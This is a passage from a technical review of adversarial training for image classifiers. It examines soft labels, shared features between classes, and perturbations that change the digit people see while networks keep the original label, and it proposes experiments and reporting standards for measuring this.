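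On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network trained this way classified 80.2% of unaltered images correctly and 50.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The strongest earlier method in the comparison reached 80.5% and 49.9%. At 16/255, under two attacks that use no gradients and therefore tend to preserve the class, the new method classified 29.6% of images correctly and the earlier one 27.2%. The two methods took about as long to train. The improvement was larger on SVHN, where accuracy on unaltered images rose from 91.9% to 94.6%.

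Only part of this comes from the mixed label. Addepalli and colleagues also trained a network with α fixed at 1, so the target was always the prediction for the unaltered image. The results below are for a strong gradient-based attack on CIFAR-10.

| Target in the class-changing step | Unaltered | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed label | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |
| Prediction for the unaltered image | 79.3% | 50.6% | 23.7% |

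These differences are small but several times larger than the variation between repeated runs of the method. The lower score at 16/255 isn't necessarily a fault, since the score counts a correct answer as an error when the attack has changed the digit's true class. Nobody labelled the attacked images, so the number of such cases is unknown.

A version for MNIST would have trouble with the reference budget, which limits the larger perturbation. If training uses perturbations of up to 0.4, this budget must be at least 0.4, close to the 0.5 that can erase any digit. The label would then incorporate the network's prediction for a nearly blank image as if the image still showed a digit.

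### Labels made deliberately worse

Soft labels can also improve robustness scores when they aren't meant to be accurate. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) perturbed both the image and the label to raise the loss. The original class keeps most of the weight, and the other classes share the rest. A wrong class's share grows with $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the network's probability for class k, so the least probable classes receive the most and the most probable wrong class receives almost nothing.

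For a nearly closed 3, this is close to the opposite of what people would say. Suppose the network gives the unaltered image probabilities of 0.95 for 3, 0.042 for 8 and 0.001 for each other digit. In their main setting, where the original class keeps at least nine times the weight of any other, their formula produces the following label.

| | 3 | 8 | Each other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.001 |
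| Weight in the perturbed label | 0.53 | less than 0.001 | 0.059 |

The attack pushes the image towards the most plausible wrong class, which for the 3 is an 8, but the label gives less weight to an 8 than to a 1 or a 7.

Accuracy still improved on CIFAR-10. Wang and Zhang trained with a single attack step at 8/255 and tested with 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 43.4% with hard labels, 53.3% when half the weight was split evenly among the nine wrong classes, and 55.3% with the perturbed labels. So ordinary label smoothing accounts for most of the improvement. They left out MNIST because its pixels are nearly black and white.

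These figures may overstate the improvement. Their best network scored 63.7% under a 100-step PGD attack on the usual loss but 60.7% under one that used a different loss, while ordinary adversarial training scored no lower under the second attack. The tests also predate AutoAttack by two years, and Cheng and colleagues noted that softened labels tend to look better under PGD. Still, if even part of the improvement is real, a soft label can help without being closer to what people see.

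### Features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, June 2025) offers an explanation of this kind that involves no wrong labels. Some features belong to several classes. Cars and trucks both have wheels, and in MNIST a 3 and an 8 share the curves on the right. These curves help rule out the other eight digits, but they also raise the score for 8 when the image shows a 3. A hard label penalises any probability for 8, so once the training loss is low, the easiest way to lower it further is to stop using the shared curves. The network then relies on fewer features and becomes less robust on new images. A soft label allows some probability for 8, so the network can keep using the curves.

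To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each internal feature of a network contributed to the score of each class on attacked test images. They compared these contributions between classes and added up the positive similarities. A higher total means the classes share more features. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at the best point in training and at the end.

| Training budget | Accuracy under attack, best | Accuracy under attack, end | Feature sharing, best | Feature sharing, end |
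|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 17.5 | 8.4 |

Feature sharing and robustness fell together in every case. When the network learned from a teacher's soft labels instead, neither fell much between the best point in training and the end.

They also analysed a simplified task with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Above a certain perturbation budget, adversarial training with hard labels gives the shared features no weight, although using them would make the classifier more robust. Label smoothing raises that budget. Every label in this model is correct, so the result shows that soft labels can help in principle even when there is no label noise to remove.

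The measurements on real networks are weaker evidence, because they show only that feature sharing and robustness fall together. A network that memorises wrong labels might also stop using shared features, so the decline in feature sharing could be either a result of label noise or a separate explanation for the loss of robustness.

The two explanations make different predictions for large budgets. Dong and colleagues expect more label noise, and so more overfitting, as the budget grows. But in the table, the loss of accuracy shrinks from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255. Wei and colleagues attribute this to networks learning fewer shared features to begin with when trained at large budgets. However, the best accuracy is also lower at large budgets, and the loss is between 10% and 12% of it at all three budgets, so the pattern hardly favours either explanation.

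The result from bilateral training is hard to reconcile with either explanation. Accurate labels and labels that preserve shared features should both give extra weight to the most similar class, but Wang and Zhang's labels give it the least. Their method still scored slightly higher than uniform smoothing, although the weak tests may explain this.

An experiment on MNIST could separate the explanations. Researchers would save perturbed digits from a training run, have a panel label them, and keep only those that everyone still labels as the original digit. They would then train one network on these images with hard labels and another with soft labels. The hard labels would all be right, so if the soft labels still reduced overfitting, label noise could not be the reason. If soft labels helped only after the researchers put back the ambiguous and changed digits, that would support Dong and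 colleagues.

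## Checking a trained classifier for the damage

A trained classifier may have learned to ignore changes that turn one digit into another, and the two scores researchers usually publish don't measure this. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the classifier gets right, so it doesn't cover these changes. Robust accuracy is measured on perturbed images, which may include some whose digit has changed, but it still counts the original label as correct for those images.

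### Why both usual scores can look good

Suppose an attack perturbs 1,000 test digits, and people still see the original digit in 900 of them and a new digit in the other 100. The table gives invented results for two classifiers that do equally well on the 900.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the original digit, among the 900 unchanged | 870 | 870 |
| Answers with the original digit, among the 100 changed | 100 | 10 |
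| Answers with the new digit, among the 100 changed | 0 | 90 |
| Robust accuracy | 97% | 88% |
| Agreement with people | 87% | 96% |

A has the higher robust accuracy because it misses every change of digit. Clean accuracy could be identical for both.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. No perturbation can change its prediction, but its clean accuracy on MNIST is only about 11%, so the problem would be easy to detect. A classifier that ignores only faint grey strokes can still have high clean accuracy, because ordinary MNIST digits have hardly any.

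The robust accuracy of a classifier that reads every image as people do has a ceiling, because the classifier loses every digit that some perturbation within the budget can change:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;1-\text{share of digits with }\varepsilon^*(x)\le\varepsilon$$

In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, a person with an image editor changed the true class of 88% of test digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, so a classifier that agrees with people could keep the original label on at most about 12% of digits under such an attack. The network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained in 2020 kept the original label on about 90% of attacked digits at this budget. If that figure holds against every possible attack, then for most digits the network must keep the original label even after changes that make people see a different digit.

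On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues put the ceiling on robust accuracy at about 90% for a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their formula for how robust accuracy grows with the scale of training levels off close to their estimate of human accuracy on attacked photographs. The human estimate is rough, so the match could be partly luck. But if the ceiling is real, a CIFAR-10 network with 97% robust accuracy at that budget would be a cause for concern.

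### Agreement with people on redrawn digits

A more direct test uses altered images that people read as a new digit, and counts how often the classifier gives that new digit. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2020 with six classifiers and the digits that their search algorithm had successfully altered. All six classifiers matched people on 99% of unaltered digits. The six include ABS, the generative classifier from Schott and colleagues; Binary-ABS, a version that rounds pixels to black or white; and "ℓ0 Sparse", a network designed to withstand changes to a small number of pixels.

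| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16%* |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 2 | 1% | 5%* | 0% | 19%* |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 8% | 19%* | 0% | 27%* |

An asterisk marks a classifier tested outside the norm or budget it was built for. Tramèr and colleagues warn against counting these results as successful attacks, because a network trained for a budget of 0.3 isn't claimed to be robust at 0.4. The 16% still describes how the network classifies such digits.

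At 0.3, the two classifiers with the highest robust accuracy are the two that never agreed with people. But there are only about 21 digits, and the undefended network's lead over the PGD-trained one rests on seven of them. If the two networks were equally good, the chance that the same one would do better on all seven is 1 in 64. About a third of the 21 probably have no true class by the 70% standard, so keeping the original label on those isn't clearly a mistake.

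The undefended network did better at 0.4 than at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues explain that when two alterations both change the digit people see, the smaller one is less likely to change a classifier's answer. With so few digits, the difference could also be due to chance.

Jacobsen and colleagues published an earlier version of the experiment in 2019, and its results are less clear. In that version, the undefended network also agreed with people on 0% of the digits altered at 0.3, so robust training could not do worse. A different undefended network could explain why this figure rose to 33% in the later version, but not why ABS rose from 0% to 14% and the ℓ0 network from 0% to 19%, so something else about the test probably changed too.

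The same uncertainty affects the digits altered in ℓ0, where more images were available. In the 2020 results, the undefended network agreed with people on 80% of these digits, while the other five classifiers agreed with people on 27% to 58%. In 2019, the undefended network's agreement was 54%, slightly lower than that of ABS (58%) and the network trained with PGD in ℓ∞ (56%).

Rauter and colleagues offer useful evidence because their two networks had the same design. PGD training lowered agreement on hand-altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%.

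### Other images give other rankings

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared nine MNIST classifiers on images made by adjusting random noise until one classifier classified it with high confidence as one digit, such as a 7, and another as a different digit, such as a 3. Thirty people then rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits. They could give several digits a high rating, or none.

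When one of the two classifiers was PGD-trained in ℓ2 and the other was an ordinary network, the images showed traces of readable digits, and people tended to see the digit that the PGD-trained network predicted. Adversarial training had apparently brought this network closer to human perception. ABS predicted people's ratings best, but it agreed with people on only 14% and 18% of the digits redrawn in ℓ∞.

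These results are compatible. Images made from noise mostly test whether a classifier detects digits where people see none, while redrawn digits test whether it misses strokes that people can see. A classifier can do well on one test and badly on the other, so anyone claiming that it agrees with people needs to specify the images.

Robust accuracy doesn't predict agreement with people well for ImageNet classifiers either. In 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 robust classifiers on computer-generated images of animals and vehicles, designed to make other robust classifiers disagree. The classifiers gave the same answer as an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

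### Training the same network at different budgets

The six published classifiers differ in design as well as in robustness. So to isolate the effect of the budget, Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to train a single network design, from Mądry and colleagues, at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Each network trained for ten passes through the data. Robust accuracy rose with the training budget.

| Training budget | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
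|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Agreement with people on redrawn digits fell as the budget rose. With training under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the sum of all pixel changes, agreement on digits altered in ℓ0 also fell as the limit rose from 5 to 15. Over the same range, robust accuracy against an attack on 25 pixels increased from 41% to 65%.

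Adversarial training also impairs recognition of redrawn digits at larger perturbation sizes than those it protects against. A network trained at 0.2 has almost no robust accuracy at 0.3, but it recognises fewer of the digits redrawn at 0.3 and 0.4 than an undefended network does. Tramèr and colleagues report that even networks robust only to perturbations below 0.1 do worse than an undefended one.

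Wrong labels are unlikely to explain that last result, because nearly every inherited label should still be right at a budget of 0.1. More plausibly, the network correctly learns that a pixel at 0.1 carries no information and then treats strokes at 0.3 the same way. A smaller budget may therefore keep the labels right without fully preventing the damage.

### A certified classifier that misses changed digits

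Robust accuracy depends on the attacks somebody has tried, but certified accuracy comes with a proof. Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified classifier from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. (This is a different team from the one that built the ℓ∞ distance network in 2021.)

The proof follows ranges of values through the network. With a budget of 0.4, a black pixel can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4 and a white one anywhere from 0.6 to 1. If a unit in the first layer computes twice the first pixel minus the second, its output must lie between −1.0 and 0.2. The usual activation function replaces negative values with 0, which leaves a range from 0 to 0.2. In general, if the inputs to a layer with weights W and offsets b have range centres c and half-widths r, then

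$$\text{output centres}=Wc+b,\qquad \text{output half-widths}=|W|\,r$$

At the last layer, this gives a lower limit $m_j$ on the label's score minus the score of each other digit j. If every $m_j$ is above zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. The limits are conservative because the method treats each unit's range as independent of the others, so the network may resist attacks on some digits that the proof doesn't cover.

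Zhang and colleagues train on these limits directly, with the loss

$$\kappa\,L(x,y)+(1-\kappa)\,L(-m,y)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is at least as large as the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. They keep training stable by combining the ranges with a tighter but slower way of calculating limits, and reduce the slower method's share as training proceeds. At a budget of 0.4, their largest network had a certified accuracy of 87.3% to 87.9%, depending on the weight κ, and a clean accuracy of 97.2% to 98.2%.

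Tramèr and colleagues ran the published network on all 100 digits their algorithm had altered at 0.4, including those that people still read as the original. The network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. (The paper's introduction gives 60%, but 63% fits better with the finding that 37% of these digits changed.) The network agreed with people on 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand.

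These totals suggest that the network missed almost every change. It departed from the original label on only four of the 100 digits, so it recognised at most four of the roughly 37 that changed. In the hand-altered set, about 44 of the 50 digits changed. The network matched people's labels on 12% of that set, or six digits, and the simplest explanation is that these were the six that didn't change. The network seems to repeat the original label, and a program that simply copied it would also get 63% and 12%. Tramèr and colleagues call 12% no better than chance, but random guessing would produce varied errors.

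The proof still correctly shows that, for at least 87% of test digits, the network outputs the original label under every perturbation within the budget. This amounts to 87% robust accuracy in practice only if the original label stays correct under all those perturbations, and at a budget of 0.4 some of them change the true digit.

The certificate can even prove the network wrong. If 87% of digits keep their prediction under every perturbation and 88% can become another digit, at least 75% must belong to both groups:

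$$87\%+88\%-100\%=75\%$$

For each of these digits, some perturbation within the budget changes which digit people see but provably leaves the network's prediction unchanged. The calculation assumes that the 50 hand-altered digits are typical of the test set. Using 76%, the lower end of the 95% interval for those 50 digits, still gives a result of 63%.

The same reasoning applies at 0.3, where the best certified accuracy from Zhang and colleagues was 93.0% and the editor changed 26% of digits. At least 19% of digits were therefore both certified and changed, or at least 9% using the lower end of the interval for the hand-altered digits. The network with 93.0% certified accuracy was also trained at 0.4, because a larger training budget gave better certificates at 0.3. A reader who saw only the test budget would underestimate how much change the network was trained to ignore.

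### Features that are too robust

Some property of MNIST must allow a network to keep the original label through such large changes and still classify new test digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the dataset contains "overly robust" features, which predict the label well and survive large perturbations but which people don't use to recognise the digit.

They illustrate this with a task that has two classes, z = +1 and z = −1, equally common. Its two main features are

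$$x_1=\frac{z}{2},\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability }\frac{1+1/k}{2}\\-z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

People judge the class by the sign of $x_1$ alone. In the real world, $k$ is large and $x_2$ is nearly useless for predicting the class. At $k = 100$, it matches the class 50.5% of the time. But the dataset's collector removes unusual examples, which brings $k$ close to 1. At $k = 1.02$, $x_2$ matches the class 99% of the time.

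With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, an attack on an example with $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=1$ can lower $x_1$ to −0.1, which changes the class people would assign. It can lower $x_2$ only to 0.4, so $x_2$ stays positive.

| The classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.6 | Agreement with people when $x_1$ changes sign and $x_2$ doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of $x_1$ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The sign of $x_2$ | 99% | 99% | 1% |

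The second classifier has much higher robust accuracy, although the first always agrees with people. The remaining 1% in the last column comes from examples whose second feature was wrong from the start. The full model also includes a small rate of labelling errors and many weak features. An ordinary classifier also uses the weak features, so very small perturbations make it fail. The same task can therefore produce both kinds of adversarial example.

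Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a similar feature in MNIST. The count is fairly predictive of an 8 in this dataset, though people wouldn't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. An attack with a budget of 0.4 can't move a black pixel past 0.5 or a white one below it, so the count barely changes, and new strokes at 0.4 don't affect it at all. This is why the fault doesn't show up on MNIST's test images, which are as clean as its training images.

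### Rotating and shifting the digits

If the fault comes from features that are predictive only because the dataset is clean, a more varied dataset should reduce it. In the two-feature task, randomising $x_2$ would force the classifier to use $x_1$. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST. They made ten copies of each image, each slightly rotated and shifted at random, ran 40 steps of PGD on each copy, and trained on the strongest result. For budgets of 0.25 and above, training converged only if the budget started at 0.2 and increased gradually.

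As the budget grew, it became harder for the network to keep the original label under the combined attack. A low robust accuracy is partly a good sign here, because moving the digits around brings images of different classes closer together, and a network can no longer keep every original label by relying on the gaps between them.

Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on digits redrawn at 0.4, but at large training budgets they still did worse than an undefended network. The transformations resemble the alignment step in the algorithm that produced the test digits, so the improvement might be smaller on digits redrawn in another way.

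### Wrong labels or a badly chosen target

None of these tests shows that wrong training labels caused the damage. Another possible explanation is that the designers asked for too much robustness and the classifiers learned it. Tramèr and colleagues blame norms and budgets that don't match human perception, rather than label noise.

There is good evidence for this objection. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that a classifier that rounds every pixel before an ordinary network reads it can confuse a 1 with a 4, even though it needs no perturbed training images. ABS and Binary-ABS also get their robustness from a generative design instead of adversarial training, yet they agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. In the comparison of training budgets, agreement was already lower at budgets where hardly any labels should be wrong.

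The certified network is harder to categorize as a case of label noise or of a bad target. It trained on ranges of pixel values, so its training data contained no individual redrawn 8 with the label 3. But its loss required the label 3 for every image within the budget, including all the redrawn 8s, which PGD may miss during training. The choice between the two terms is mostly one of wording, because the target consists of inherited labels.

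If wrong labels cause the damage in PGD training, correcting them should repair it, and researchers could keep the large perturbation budget. If the damage comes mainly from the network learning to ignore faint strokes in correctly labelled images, correcting a few labels will help little. The retraining experiment by Rauter and colleagues shows that labels matter a great deal for 500 deliberately redrawn digits, but PGD may change the true class of far fewer images.

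### An experiment to separate the two

A controlled comparison would keep the images and the budget the same and change only the labels. The images have to come from a recorded training run, since attacks on two networks would soon produce different images.

1. Train a network with PGD at 0.4, save perturbed images throughout, and have people label them. Set aside the images without a true class.
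2. Train three new networks from the same starting weights on the saved images, in the same order. The first gets the inherited labels and the second the human labels. For the third, replace each changed digit with another saved image that kept its class.
3. Give all three the same additional training on fresh PGD images at 0.1, where inherited labels should nearly always be right. Without fresh attacks, the networks would probably lose much of their robustness.
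4. Test all three on new redrawn digits that people have labelled, and repeat the experiment with several sets of starting weights.

The third network separates two effects of human labels, which remove a wrong example and add a right one, such as an 8 with faint strokes. The difference between the first and third networks measures the harm from wrong labels, and the difference between the third and second measures the benefit of the added examples. If all three networks ignore redrawn strokes about equally often, the labels aren't the main cause of that error.

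The experiment would need many human answers. If 2% of the saved images have changed class, 10,000 images contain about 200 changed digits, and collecting three answers per image would take 30,000 answers. The test set also has to be much larger than 21 digits, because at that size a single image shifts the result by almost five percentage points. With 400 redrawn digits, the 95% interval for each network's agreement with people extends at most about five points either way.

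### What to report

Rauter and colleagues recommend that papers on defences routinely report how a classifier performs on invariance-based examples. The table lists the information needed to interpret such a result and gives it for the certified network at 0.4.

| Item | What to state | Certified network at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and budget | Both, for training and for testing, with the pixel scale | ℓ∞, 0.4 for both, pixels from 0 to 1 |
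| Clean accuracy | Share of unaltered test digits classified correctly | 97.2% to 98.2% |
| Class-preserving attacks | Accuracy on attacked digits that people still read as the original | Not separated from class-changing attacks; certified accuracy is above 87% for both together |
| Class-changing attacks | Share of changed digits for which the classifier gives the new digit | At most 4 of about 37 altered by the algorithm; probably none of about 44 altered by hand |
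| Human protocol | Number of labellers, judgements per image, agreement threshold, treatment of unclear images | 40 people with 100 digits each; a 70% threshold for counting a digit as changed |

For the third item, people have to label the attacked images themselves. A small budget makes it less likely that an attack changes the digit, but the check is still needed unless an audit has already covered that budget and kind of attack.

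The fourth item needs an undefended network tested on the same images for comparison. Without one, an agreement of 0% could simply mean that the digits are hard for any classifier, as in the 2019 results. Reporting counts as well as percentages also helps, as does separating errors where the classifier predicts the original label from those where it predicts a third digit. Only the first kind shows that the classifier missed the change.

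The human protocol should measure how well people agree with each other, since no classifier can be expected to do better. One way is to compare each person's answer with the majority answer of the others, as Reznik and colleagues did. Agreement is likely to be higher on clearly redrawn digits than on partly changed ones.

Tramèr and colleagues published their altered digits with the labels people gave them, so anyone with a trained MNIST classifier can run a first check without recruiting labellers. But the set is small, and a classifier trained on similar digits could score well on it and still miss other changes. New digits altered by a different method would make a fairer test.
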